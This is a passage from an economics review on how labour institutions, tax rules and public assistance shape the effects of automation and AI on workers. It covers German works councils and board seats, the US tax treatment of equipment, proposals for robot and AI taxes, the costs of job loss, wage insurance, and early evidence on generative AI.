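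But the digital effect is suspiciously large. The law gave a representative body to about 9 more firms in every 100, yet nearly 6 more in every 100 invested in digital tools. If the representative bodies explained the whole increase, getting one would raise a firm's chance of investing by about 60 percentage points, from roughly one in three to almost certain. Above the same cut-off of 15 employees, workers also had more protection against unfair dismissal, and firms could use a public scheme that tops up wages during a reorganisation. Belloc and colleagues tried to allow for these rules, but the size of the estimate suggests that the rules still affect the result, or that employers respond to the mere possibility of a representative body.

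German evidence on how works councils affect the adoption of digital technology is mixed. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* found less digital equipment in workplaces with works councils in general, but more of it where a large share of employees did physically demanding jobs. Workers may welcome a machine that lifts heavy loads but resist one that monitors them. If so, works councils affect which machines a firm buys more than how many it buys.

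In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025), researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and elsewhere followed individual employees in German plants that had begun to use robots. After the robots arrived, existing employees were less likely to leave if their plant had a works council. One of the researchers, Schlenker, adds in ZEW's *Technologisation* that robots also raised productivity more in plants with works councils. Schlenker thinks the councils helped to choose suitable robots and made sure that staff were trained to use them.

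These plants use the same technology but differ in whether they have a works council, a comparison that most studies of unions and robots lack. Both firms and workers seem to gain when a plant has the technology and a council. However, works councils are not assigned at random, because German workers have to set them up themselves. They may do so more often in stable, well-managed firms that would have retrained their staff anyway. The study also tracked people who were already employed, so it does not show whether the plants hired fewer newcomers.

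### Seats on the board

Germany also gives workers seats on company boards, and a 1994 reform allowed an unusually good test of their effects. Until then, every German stock corporation had to give its employees at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints the managers and approves large investments. The reform removed this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it permanently for those founded before August 1994. Similar firms founded just before and just after that date have therefore had different boards ever since.

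In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared firms founded just before and just after the cut-off. To allow for other changes at the time, they subtracted the corresponding difference among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. They found no sign that founders had timed their paperwork to avoid worker directors.

The firms with worker directors had about 40 to 50% more long-term capital, such as buildings and machinery, whereas owners should have invested less in them if hold-up were the main effect of worker power. These firms also produced 16 to 21% more per employee and outsourced less of their work. Their employment was if anything slightly higher, and it had shifted somewhat towards skilled workers, which one would not expect if owners had bought the equipment to replace their staff.

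Median wages were only 2 to 3.4% higher at firms with worker directors, a difference that could be due to chance. With or without worker directors, a firm that produced 10% more per worker paid about 0.9% more, so a 20% rise in output per worker would raise pay by about 2%. Worker directors seem to have changed how much firms invested without changing how they divided the gains.

One explanation is that a seat on the board lets workers take part in the decision before the firm spends the money. Meetings between worker directors and owners year after year may also make it easier to keep the kind of advance agreement that avoids hold-up. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) point out that worker directors also have a reason to be moderate, because shareholders hold the majority and worker directors can achieve something only by persuading them.

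Jäger and colleagues also note that some of the extra investment may be wasteful, because workers may prefer a firm to put its profits into buildings and machines instead of paying them out. The firms' profitability did not clearly change, which suggests that the investment was neither a great success nor a great waste. In the version published in 2021, they write more cautiously that board seats for workers "if anything" increase investment, and that the labour share was unaffected. These findings still give little support to the fear that such seats drive capital away, at least in a country where works councils already existed and shareholders kept control.

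Reforms that gave workers a voice therefore had different effects from laws that raised their pay. Minimum wages made workers more expensive without giving them a say in the choice of machines, and firms responded by using more robots. Representation gave workers some influence over equipment and training. In the best-identified studies, investment held steady or grew, with some sign of a shift towards tools that people use. However, these reforms had little effect on wages. The difference between the two kinds of reform fits Acemoglu's argument that the form of a labour institution matters as well as its strength.

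### How to compare the tax on a worker with the tax on a machine

Taxes can influence whether a firm uses a person or a machine, without any bargaining. Economists compare the taxes on each by calculating effective tax rates, which take deductions into account as well as official rates. For labour, the calculation is fairly simple. If a worker costs a firm $100 a day in total and takes home $75 after payroll and income taxes, the effective rate is 25%.

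For equipment, the effective tax rate depends on when the firm may deduct the price from its taxable profit. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, brings in $1,100 a year later and is then worthless, and the tax on profit is 21%. If the firm deducts the price in the year the income arrives, it pays $21 in tax on its $100 profit and keeps $79. The tax reduces its return from 10% to 7.9%, so the effective rate is also 21%.

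Now suppose the law lets the firm deduct the whole $1,000 immediately. The firm saves $210 in tax on its other profits, so the machine costs it $790. A year later it pays $231 in tax on the $1,100 and keeps $869, a return of 10% on $790. The official rate is still 21%, but the effective rate is zero. If the firm borrows the $790 at 10% and can deduct the interest, it ends up about $17 ahead on a machine that would only have broken even without tax. Shareholders and lenders may also pay tax on their own income from the firm, which raises the combined rate.

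Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) used such methods in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* and concluded that the American tax system favours automation. They estimated the effective tax on labour at about 25% over the past few decades, according to Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*. The rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from about 15% in the 1990s to about 5%, according to a summary by the Tax Foundation, a Washington research organisation that generally favours lower taxes on investment.

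A difference of this size can reverse a firm's decision. In the table, before tax, a person can do a task for slightly less than a machine. For simplicity, each tax rate is a share of everything the firm pays for the person or the machine.

| | By hand | By machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost before tax | $75 | $77 |
| Cost to the firm with labour taxed at 25% and machines at 5% | $100 | $81 |
| Cost to the firm with both taxed at 25% | $100 | $103 |

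Under the unequal taxes, the firm saves $19 by using the machine, although the machine uses $2 more of the economy's resources than the worker would. The government collects about $21 less in tax, and this lost revenue covers both the firm's saving and the extra $2. Acemoglu and colleagues call such cases excessive automation. With equal taxes, the firm would keep the worker.

In practice, equal rates might not be enough, because a tax on profit applies only to the owner's return and not to the part of the machine's cost that covers wear. If $57 of the $77 is wear and $20 is return, a 25% tax on the return raises the machine's cost to only about $84, and the firm still buys it. This matters most for equipment and software that wear out or go out of date quickly, since little of their cost is return.

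### How much automation is too much?

To estimate the total effect, Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of the American economy in which firms assign each task to people or machines. They then looked for the taxes that would raise the same revenue with the least economic harm. The best system in the model would tax capital at about 27% and labour at about 18%. Compared with the taxes of the 2010s, it would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points.

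These figures are calculated, since no government has made the change. They depend first on how people respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that saving responds to its after-tax return about as strongly as work responds to pay. If a higher tax instead drove a lot of capital abroad, or led people to save much less, the best tax on capital would be lower and the case for raising it weaker.

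They also assume that employment is too low to begin with. In their model, bargaining or similar frictions keep wages above the least that people would work for, so some people who want a job at the going wage cannot get one. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the economy therefore loses more than the firm saves. The loss is most serious for tasks that firms only just find worth automating, because the machine saves them very little.

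If a government cannot adopt the best taxes, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a special tax on automation, combined with lower taxes on labour or on other capital. These more modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96%. Combining an automation tax with lower taxes on capital in general would create many more jobs than the uniform cuts in capital taxes that the United States made between 2000 and 2018.

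The Tax Foundation objects that their example of self-checkout machines leaves out any useful work cashiers can do once they no longer run the tills. In the model, displaced workers can move to other tasks, but the gain from that is small if the machine saves little. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020), replying to a similar proposal from MIT's Work of the Future project, objects more broadly that higher taxes on machinery would slow productivity growth, and wage growth with it. Both sides agree that a machine which raises productivity a great deal is good for wages, but they disagree about how many of the machines that firms buy because of the tax system do that.

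### Plants that bought machines and hired people

Since 2001, American tax law has let firms immediately deduct a large part of the price of new equipment, a rule known as bonus depreciation. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn, Kevin Roberts and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato studied its effect on manufacturing plants.

The rule was worth more in industries where firms would otherwise have had to wait longer to deduct the cost of their equipment, such as fifteen years rather than three. Curtis and colleagues therefore compared plants in industries with slow deductions to plants in other industries, before and after the rule began. If the subsidy had mainly encouraged firms to replace workers with machines, employment should have fallen in the plants that gained most.

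Employment rose instead. Those plants invested more and hired more workers than the others, and the number of production workers grew most. Curtis and colleagues explain that cheaper equipment lowers production costs, so a plant can cut its prices and sell more, and it needs workers to operate the additional machines. Plants with low labour costs also increased investment the most, which is the opposite of what one would expect if managers had used the subsidy to replace expensive workers.

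Although the plants grew, neither average pay nor productivity rose. This fits poorly with the productivity bandwagon view, in which more capital per plant should eventually raise output per worker and wages. Part of the reason average pay did not rise may be that the plants hired new people at lower wages, which can hold down the average even when nobody's pay has fallen.

### Can both be right?

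Acemoglu and colleagues expect cheap capital to eliminate jobs, while Curtis and colleagues found that it created them. The results may differ partly because they measure different things. Industries with a larger tax advantage may have drawn workers and orders away from industries with a smaller one, so the favoured plants could have grown relative to the rest while total employment stayed the same or even fell. A comparison of plants cannot detect a loss that affects all of them, just as a comparison of regions could not show what robots did to the whole country.

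In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (2020), Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties instead of plants. Counties whose industries benefited most from the rule gained jobs overall, which makes it less likely that the growing factories simply took workers from their neighbours. These counties might still have taken business from other counties. Earnings per worker again showed no clear gain.

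A more important difference is that bonus depreciation applies to kilns, forklifts, lathes and delivery vans as well as to robots, and most of this equipment needs someone to run it. A tax cut for all equipment can therefore create jobs on average even if the part that pays for robots destroys jobs.

In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (2021), Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang found signs that the same tax break helped some workers and replaced others, depending on the work they did. American states decide whether to copy a federal rule that lets smaller firms deduct the cost of equipment immediately. In states that copied it, the firms that qualified bought more equipment and computers and employed more skilled workers, but they cut routine jobs.

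These studies weaken the case for taxing all equipment more heavily, because such a tax would also discourage firms from buying machines that create work. They fit better with the second proposal by Acemoglu and colleagues, a narrow tax on automation with lower taxes on other capital. But a tax office would have to decide which machines count as automation, and the history of the assembly line and the spinning machine suggests that it couldn't tell by inspecting them. A robot that lets a firm win new orders, for example, may create more work than it replaces.

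The studies show that taxes change how many machines firms buy, but not that taxes change what a given machine does to workers. The results for routine and skilled workers concern the nature of the technology. If taxes count as an institution in this debate, they affect workers mainly by changing how much technology firms adopt.

### What the law says now

The United States has since reduced the after-tax cost of equipment further. A 2017 law let firms deduct the full price of most equipment immediately, but the share they could deduct immediately began to shrink in 2023 and was due to reach zero in 2027. The tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 made the full deduction permanent for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. Firms may also immediately deduct the cost of research in the United States, including software development, and, for some years, the cost of certain new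 factory buildings.

Supporters of bonus depreciation do not regard it as a subsidy, because firms have always been able to deduct wages in the year they pay them, and an immediate deduction treats machines the same way. They are right about the tax on profit. But workers also pay income tax on their wages, and they and their employers together pay payroll taxes of about 15% on most earnings, while robots incur no payroll tax. In an interview with Brookings, the research institute that published the study of the tax code, Acemoglu described bonus depreciation as an artificial incentive to adopt "less-than-worthwhile automation".

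Part of the payroll tax buys workers a pension, so the true gap is somewhat smaller than the difference in tax rates. The 2025 law covers almost all equipment in every state, so it will be hard to use as an experiment. Researchers will again have to compare industries that gained more from it with industries that gained less.

South Korea has moved slightly in the other direction. It used to give firms a tax credit worth 3 to 7% of what they spent on equipment that raises productivity, including automation, with the highest rate for small firms. In 2017 the government announced that it would cut the credit by up to two percentage points, so a firm buying a $100,000 machine would lose at most $2,000. The change reduced a subsidy and imposed no new tax on robots, although newspapers called it the world's first robot tax.

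Such a cut could provide a useful test because it applied specifically to automation equipment and affected firms of different sizes differently. But large firms were already among the world's heaviest users of robots, and rapid increases in the minimum wage from 2018 would have pushed them to automate more. A simple comparison of robot purchases before and after the cut would not separate its effect from that of the minimum wage.

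### Should governments tax robots?

Many economists start from a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. If a government can tax incomes and purchases as it likes, it should not interfere with how firms produce things. Suppose a robot saves a firm $10,000 a year and costs a worker $6,000. A tax that stops the firm from buying the robot protects the worker but gives up the $4,000 net gain. It would be better to let the firm buy the robot, tax the firm's owners $6,000 and give the money to the worker.

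In practice, governments rarely know who has lost what, and they cannot compensate each person separately. Recent arguments for a robot tax start from this difficulty. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, considers workers who chose a routine occupation before robots became cheap and are now too old to change. An income tax cannot easily help these workers without also helping others who earn the same. A tax on robots raises demand for the routine work they do.

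The tax should be temporary, though. Young people can still choose another occupation, and a permanent robot tax would encourage them to enter jobs that machines are about to take over. In the model, the best tax falls to zero once the older routine workers have all retired.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculate how high the tax should be, using few assumptions about how the economy works. They rely mainly on estimates of how one more robot changes the wages of rich and poor workers. With estimates for the United States, they find a tax of 1 to 3.7% of the price of a robot, which is modest compared with the effect of an immediate deduction. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation advances and inequality grows, because it depends on how much the next robot would add to inequality. That may be little if earlier robots have already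 caused most of the increase.

Both arguments are about fairness, but *Inefficient Automation*, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, gives a reason to slow automation that would apply even if a government did not care about inequality. Displaced workers take years to find and learn a new occupation, and many cannot borrow enough to maintain their spending in the meantime. When firms decide how fast to automate, they count the future savings from a machine but ignore how badly the workers it displaces need money now. In the model, a slower pace is worth about 4% of people's consumption, and much of this gain remains even if the government also provides generous support such as unemployment benefits.

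That result would not hold if the government could lend displaced workers money cheaply, or if they could move to new work within months. It also supports slowing automation, but not reducing how much eventually happens. Foreign competition is another problem for any robot tax. If one country taxes robots and its neighbours do not, a factory may move abroad, and its workers then lose their jobs anyway.

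### Taxing AI

AI is harder to tax than robots, because a firm that uses it may not own any machines. In an interview with Axios in May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax", named after the small pieces of text that language models process. Whenever a customer paid to use a model, perhaps 3% of the AI company's revenue would go to the government, which would distribute it. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on labour proposed a robot tax on large companies that replace workers with AI or machines.

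A token tax is easy to collect from a few large companies, but a nurse who uses a model to check a dosage would pay it at the same rate as a firm that has closed its call centre. At 3% it would hardly affect anyone's decision to automate, so it is best seen as a way to share the gains. A tax on firms that replace workers would influence that decision, but someone would have to establish that a worker was replaced. A company could avoid the tax by not filling posts when people leave, and a new company that never employed anyone would owe nothing.

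A token tax would also miss firms that run freely available models on their own computers. Governments could instead tax chips, electricity, or profits wherever they arise. Taxing profits avoids the need to define AI, but under the 2025 law an American company can immediately deduct the full cost of the chips it buys, so a firm that keeps expanding its data centres may have little taxable profit for years.

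Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), are more concerned with revenue. The United States collects most federal taxes from wages, through income and payroll taxes. If AI greatly reduced the labour share, governments would lose much of that money just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes at first, since people who live on capital income also pay these when they spend it. If a growing share of the economy's output later went to building more chips and power stations for AI systems, less of it would reach consumers, and governments would need to tax capital more directly.

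## Public assistance and the fate of displaced workers

After a machine takes over someone's work, public policy can still affect how soon they find another job, what it pays, and how much money their household has in the meantime.

Economists measure the effects of layoffs by matching each worker who loses a job with a similar worker who does not, and following both for years. Suppose both workers earn €30,000 before the layoff. Five years later, the displaced worker earns €27,000 and the other earns €31,500. The displaced worker's pay has fallen by 10%, but the layoff has cost that worker €4,500 a year, or 15% of former pay, because without it the worker would probably be earning €31,500.

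Most of these studies cover closures and mass layoffs. A firm that dismisses one person may have picked its least productive employee, who might have earned less in later years anyway, whereas a plant that closes dismisses everyone.

### The cost of losing a job in seven countries

Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, applied the same rules to official employment records from seven European countries. They followed people aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with their employer and left when the workplace shed 30% or more of its staff. Using the same rules matters because the choice of method can greatly change the results. Comparing displaced workers only with people who never change employer can double the estimated loss, and earlier studies with differing methods suggested that Italians lost less than Danes.

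The table shows the estimated effects of losing a job. Earnings are before tax, exclude state benefits and count as zero for anyone out of work.

| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Chance of having a job after 5 years, in percentage points | Daily pay of those in work after 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 | −8% |
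| France | −20% | −12% | −6 | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 | −17% |

Most of the gap between north and south comes from people who never return to work. Of the southern Europeans who lost their jobs in 2010, between 15 and 25% had not found another five years later, and women were more likely than men to leave work permanently. The records don't include undeclared work, so they may exaggerate the southern losses, and the Spanish data begin only in 2007, just before a deep slump.

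Losses in Germany are similar to those in Austria. German firms that installed robots tended to keep their existing staff, but Germans who lose a job in a mass layoff fare worse than Danes or Swedes who do. A country can therefore be good at preventing dismissals without being good at helping people recover from them.

The effects of losing a job therefore vary widely between countries, as the institutional view predicts. It remains to be shown that institutions cause this variation, and that losing a job to a machine has similar effects to losing one for other reasons.

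Bertheau and colleagues find that age, sex, length of service and type of employer explain little of the gap. In a column for VoxEU, they report that active labour-market policy does help predict it. These are programmes that try to get people into work, such as training and help with job searches, rather than benefits that replace lost pay. Where the programmes' share of labour-market spending was ten percentage points larger, earnings losses after three years were about five points smaller, with a margin of error from one to nine points. This share alone accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses between countries and years. Employment protection, union coverage and the generosity of unemployment benefits did not reliably predict losses.

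In a recession, spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically, so the active share falls just when displaced workers have the most trouble finding jobs. That could produce the same pattern even if training had no effect. Bertheau and colleagues control for the unemployment rate and get similar results when they measure active spending as a share of national income. The pattern also holds within countries over time. But governments that spend more on training may have improved other things at the same time, and with seven countries it is hard to rule this out.

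Training also cannot easily restore one part of the lost pay. Some firms pay more than others for similar workers, and displaced people often end up at firms that pay less. The share of the fall in daily pay explained by these moves ranges from about a third in Spain to all of it in Portugal. These workers have lost extra pay that came from their old employer, and new skills will restore it only if they lead to a job at another well-paying firm.

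### When the employer automates

*What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) examines job losses that follow automation. The researchers used a Dutch survey in which firms report what they pay outside specialists for systems such as self-service checkouts, warehouse equipment and automated customer service. Because firms tend to make such investments in bursts, they dated a firm's automation to a year in which it spent at least three times its usual share of costs on these services. They compared employees who had been at the firm for at least three years with similar people at firms that automated at least five years later. Firms that never automate would have been a poor comparison, because their employment follows a different trend.

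Over five years, the average established employee of an automating firm lost 9% of one year's earnings. Older workers and employees of small firms lost more. When firms invested in computers instead, their employees lost nothing.

The average loss, 9% of one year's pay spread over five years, is much smaller than the losses from mass layoffs, but it covers everyone at the firm, and most of them kept their jobs. If one employee in ten lost a job because of the new system and those workers bore the entire loss, each would have lost 90% of a year's pay.

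A 2020 draft of the study put the loss slightly higher, at 10% of a year's pay, or about €4,000. The loss grew from 1% of pay in the first year to 3% in the fifth as people gradually left. On average, employees spent 13 more days out of work over the five years. The researchers found no clear fall in daily pay among those with jobs, and attributed the loss mainly to time out of work. But 13 days is only 4 or 5% of a year, so some of the loss probably came from lower pay that their data could not measure precisely.

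State benefits replaced about €600 of the €4,000 in lost earnings, or 15%, although Dutch workers could then draw unemployment benefits for up to 38 months. The calculation leaves out early pensions, which a few more people took, and the tax people no longer paid on the lost earnings. Their households were therefore protected against somewhat more than 15% of the loss.

Automation also helps some workers at the firms that adopt it. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed Dutch employees from 2009 to 2020. After firms adopted robots, manual workers in routine or replaceable jobs earned less and were less likely to be employed, while workers not directly affected by the robots gained. About half of these differences arose because firms that adopt robots hire people with better earning prospects, even before the robots arrive. A study that ignored this would estimate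 the robots' effect on the gap between the two groups at about twice its true size.

The Dutch studies show the effect of automation under one set of laws. Researchers would have to apply the same method in a country with weaker support to learn whether those laws reduced the damage.

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), by Per-Anders Edin, Georg Graetz and colleagues, followed workers in Sweden from 1986 to 2013 and compared those whose occupations shrank sharply with similar people in other occupations. The average worker in these shrinking occupations lost no more than 2 to 5% of earnings over the whole period, while those who began near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost up to 8 to 11%. The study is only indirect evidence about public assistance, because new technology caused many of these declines but not all of them, and the small average loss could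 be due to a healthy job market as much as to Sweden's retraining programmes.

Losses in Sweden also vary widely around the average. According to *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023), young, well-educated city dwellers outside manufacturing lose little when their workplace closes, while others in the same closure suffer large and lasting losses. The worst-hit groups are better insured than other displaced workers, but this advantage has shrunk, so more of their lost earnings now comes out of their disposable income. Earnings data alone would not show this change in public support.

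### Wage insurance and retraining

The United States has tried the wage insurance that Frey recommends, though only for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Under the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, these workers normally had to attend training and received unemployment benefits for longer than usual. Those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government made up as much as half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from $1,000 a week to $700 could receive $150 a week.

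*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, the age at which wage insurance becomes available, with people who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to claim at 50, which discourages work and would hide part of the gain from wage insurance. To correct for this, the researchers measured the same difference among workers whose trade assistance claims the Labor Department had rejected, and subtracted it.

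Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared by the end of the fourth. Over those four years, they earned over $18,000 more than they otherwise would have, a large gain compared with the $68,630 earned by workers who just missed the age limit. This gain excludes the subsidy itself, so wage insurance raised what people earned from work as well as topping up their income.

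The insurance worked by getting people back to work about three months sooner. They were no more likely than other displaced workers to move into growing industries, relocate or find better employers. They also did not accept lower wages than other displaced workers, as critics of such subsidies had feared. Together, the government's savings on unemployment benefits and the additional taxes it collected exceeded what it spent on the insurance.

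These estimates are for people who probably knew about the scheme, and the effects are smaller when the researchers include everyone. Trials in Canada and Germany attracted few participants, and their measured effects were small or very uncertain. The Canadian scheme required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and the German one required them to apply before starting the new job. In the American programme, more than 40% of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded many of them.

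A larger programme might also do less good per person. If only a few displaced workers have a reason to search harder, they may just reach vacancies before other jobseekers do. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this in France by varying the share of young jobseekers in each area who received intensive help. The help got people into stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who did not receive it, especially where jobs were scarce, as they might be after a wave of automation.

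The evidence on retraining is mixed. An official evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2012 found that participants worked less while they trained and still earned no more than similar workers four years later. But people who enter training may have worse prospects to begin with. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) avoids this problem by using differences in how readily officials approved applications. Workers who received assistance because their case happened to reach a lenient official earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though by the end of that period they no longer earned more each year.

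Using records from Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance works faster, and it may suit older workers better because they have fewer years to use a new skill.

An American who lost a job to a robot could get help from the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme only if foreign trade was also to blame. The Labor Department has been unable to approve new groups of workers since July 2022, when the programme's legal authority lapsed.

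### Do benefits keep people out of work?

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds a job, so generous benefits give people less reason to find one quickly. If people lose skills or employers' confidence while they are out of work, support meant to protect them could leave them earning less.

Unemployment benefits do keep people out of work longer, but the effect is usually modest. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2012) compared Germans just above and below the ages at which people qualified for longer benefits. Each extra month of entitlement kept people out of work for only about three or four more days. The American data on wage insurance show a similar effect from disability benefits. Among displaced workers who did not qualify for trade assistance, employment was lower just above the age at which disability benefits become easier to get.

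On the other hand, Denmark and Sweden have some of the most generous welfare states in Europe and the smallest losses after a layoff. They also spend heavily on training and expect people who receive benefits to look for work. The objection therefore applies more to benefits that people can draw for years without help or pressure to find a job than to public support in general. Wage insurance avoids the problem because it pays only people who have gone back to work.

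Even support that slightly prolongs unemployment may be worthwhile for people who cannot otherwise pay the rent. But such support changes household income more than it changes the labour market. In the Netherlands, benefits mostly affected household income, and they offset only a small part of the lost income.

### Robots and the 2016 election

Another reason to compensate workers, Frey argues, is that those who lose from new technology may vote for politicians who would hold it back. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) examined whether robots helped Donald Trump win the American presidency in 2016.

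They used each local labour market's mix of industries to estimate how much robot use had grown there between 2011 and 2015. They then compared this growth with the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. They controlled for education, race, unemployment, manufacturing jobs and exposure to Chinese imports, and compared only counties in the same state.

Local troubles might have changed both an area's industries and its politics, so the preferred estimate uses the area's 1980 industries as an instrument. One more robot per thousand workers raised Trump's vote share by about 1.3 percentage points. The average county had gained 0.8 robots per thousand workers, which would account for roughly one of the almost six points Republicans gained on average.

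Frey and colleagues then calculated how the close states would have voted if robot use had grown more slowly. The table shows Trump's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where Hillary Clinton would have won. A candidate needed 270 electoral votes to win.

| | Actual result | 10% less growth in robots | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
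| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

The claim that robots decided the election depends on Pennsylvania, which would have switched sides by a hundredth of a percentage point, and only if robot use had barely grown. Without the instrument, the estimated effect is about 0.5 points per robot instead of 1.3. At that rate only Michigan would have switched, and Trump would still have won. A second instrument, based on robot use in Europe, was too weak to help once the researchers included all their controls.

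The smaller claim, that Trump gained more where robots spread faster, is better supported. But American robots are concentrated in car-making areas, where Trump also campaigned against factories moving to Mexico. The study controls for Chinese imports more directly than for Mexican competition. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without the robots, but some factories that installed them might otherwise have lost business to foreign rivals.

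### Does compensation reduce the backlash?

Frey and colleagues conclude that governments must share the benefits of automation more widely to avoid a backlash against technology. Their study does not test this remedy, because it does not compare places with different levels of public assistance.

Yotam Margalit made such a comparison for trade. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), he found that President George W. Bush lost votes between 2000 and 2004 where foreign competition had destroyed jobs, but lost fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Frey would expect this pattern. But places where more workers received help may also have had better-organised unions or employers, which could have influenced the vote.

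In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Thiemo Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party rose most among the people and in the areas that lost most from Britain's welfare cuts after 2010. These findings show that withdrawing public assistance can anger voters. Fetzer did not study automation, so his results do not show that assistance makes voters more willing to accept it.

In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer used surveys that followed the same people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. He found that routine workers turned to right-wing populists mainly while they still had their jobs and felt their social position slipping. Those who became unemployed were more likely to stop voting. Policies aimed only at displaced workers, such as wage insurance and retraining, do nothing for people who still have their jobs, unless the promise of help makes them less afraid.

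People who vote for an angry outsider are also not necessarily voting against machines. Trump hardly mentioned automation in 2016, and the tax law he signed the next year made it cheaper for firms to buy equipment. During the Luddite protests, the British government used 12,000 soldiers to protect machines, and there is only weak evidence that poor relief made workers more willing to accept the machines. Technical progress has therefore continued without much compensation for the losers, at least where they could not vote or did not blame machines. Margalit's results suggest that compensation may reduce political anger after job losses, but Frey's stronger claim that progress depends on compensation remains unproven.

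## Early evidence from AI at work

Generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, reached offices almost everywhere within about two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Economists can therefore compare its effects under different labour rules. According to *AI and the job market*, from the EU's European Training Foundation, countries with strong labour protection and effective talks between unions and employers are better placed to use AI to improve jobs rather than erode them. If that is right, young office workers in the Nordic countries should be faring better than those in the United States.

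### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most closely watched figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Software developers and office clerks rank high, while cleaners and construction workers rank low.

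Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11% after November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew by 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more than before. Base pay hardly changed.

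Other changes in these years may also have affected young office workers. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, which may have made firms cautious about hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stays at about 18 percentage points. Allowing for remote work reduces it to 15. Allowing for education halves it to 9, since exposed jobs tend to employ graduates. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

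The firms in the ADP payroll records may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in those records but 2 points in a large government survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. If the survey is right about the whole economy, the United States saw little decline by 2024 that weak labour laws could explain.

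By the end of 2025, the decline was visible in official employment records too. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44. Young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16% relative to the older group and to other industries. But they also find declines of 15% and 18% in the same industries after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but they have not this time.

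### Danish firms that adopted AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about their use of AI. They ran the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, with about 25,000 usable answers each time, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

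Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before chatbots existed. Since then, the two groups' earnings and hours have moved together, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total employment either. But in workplaces with active AI policies, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, many of which involved checking the AI's output.

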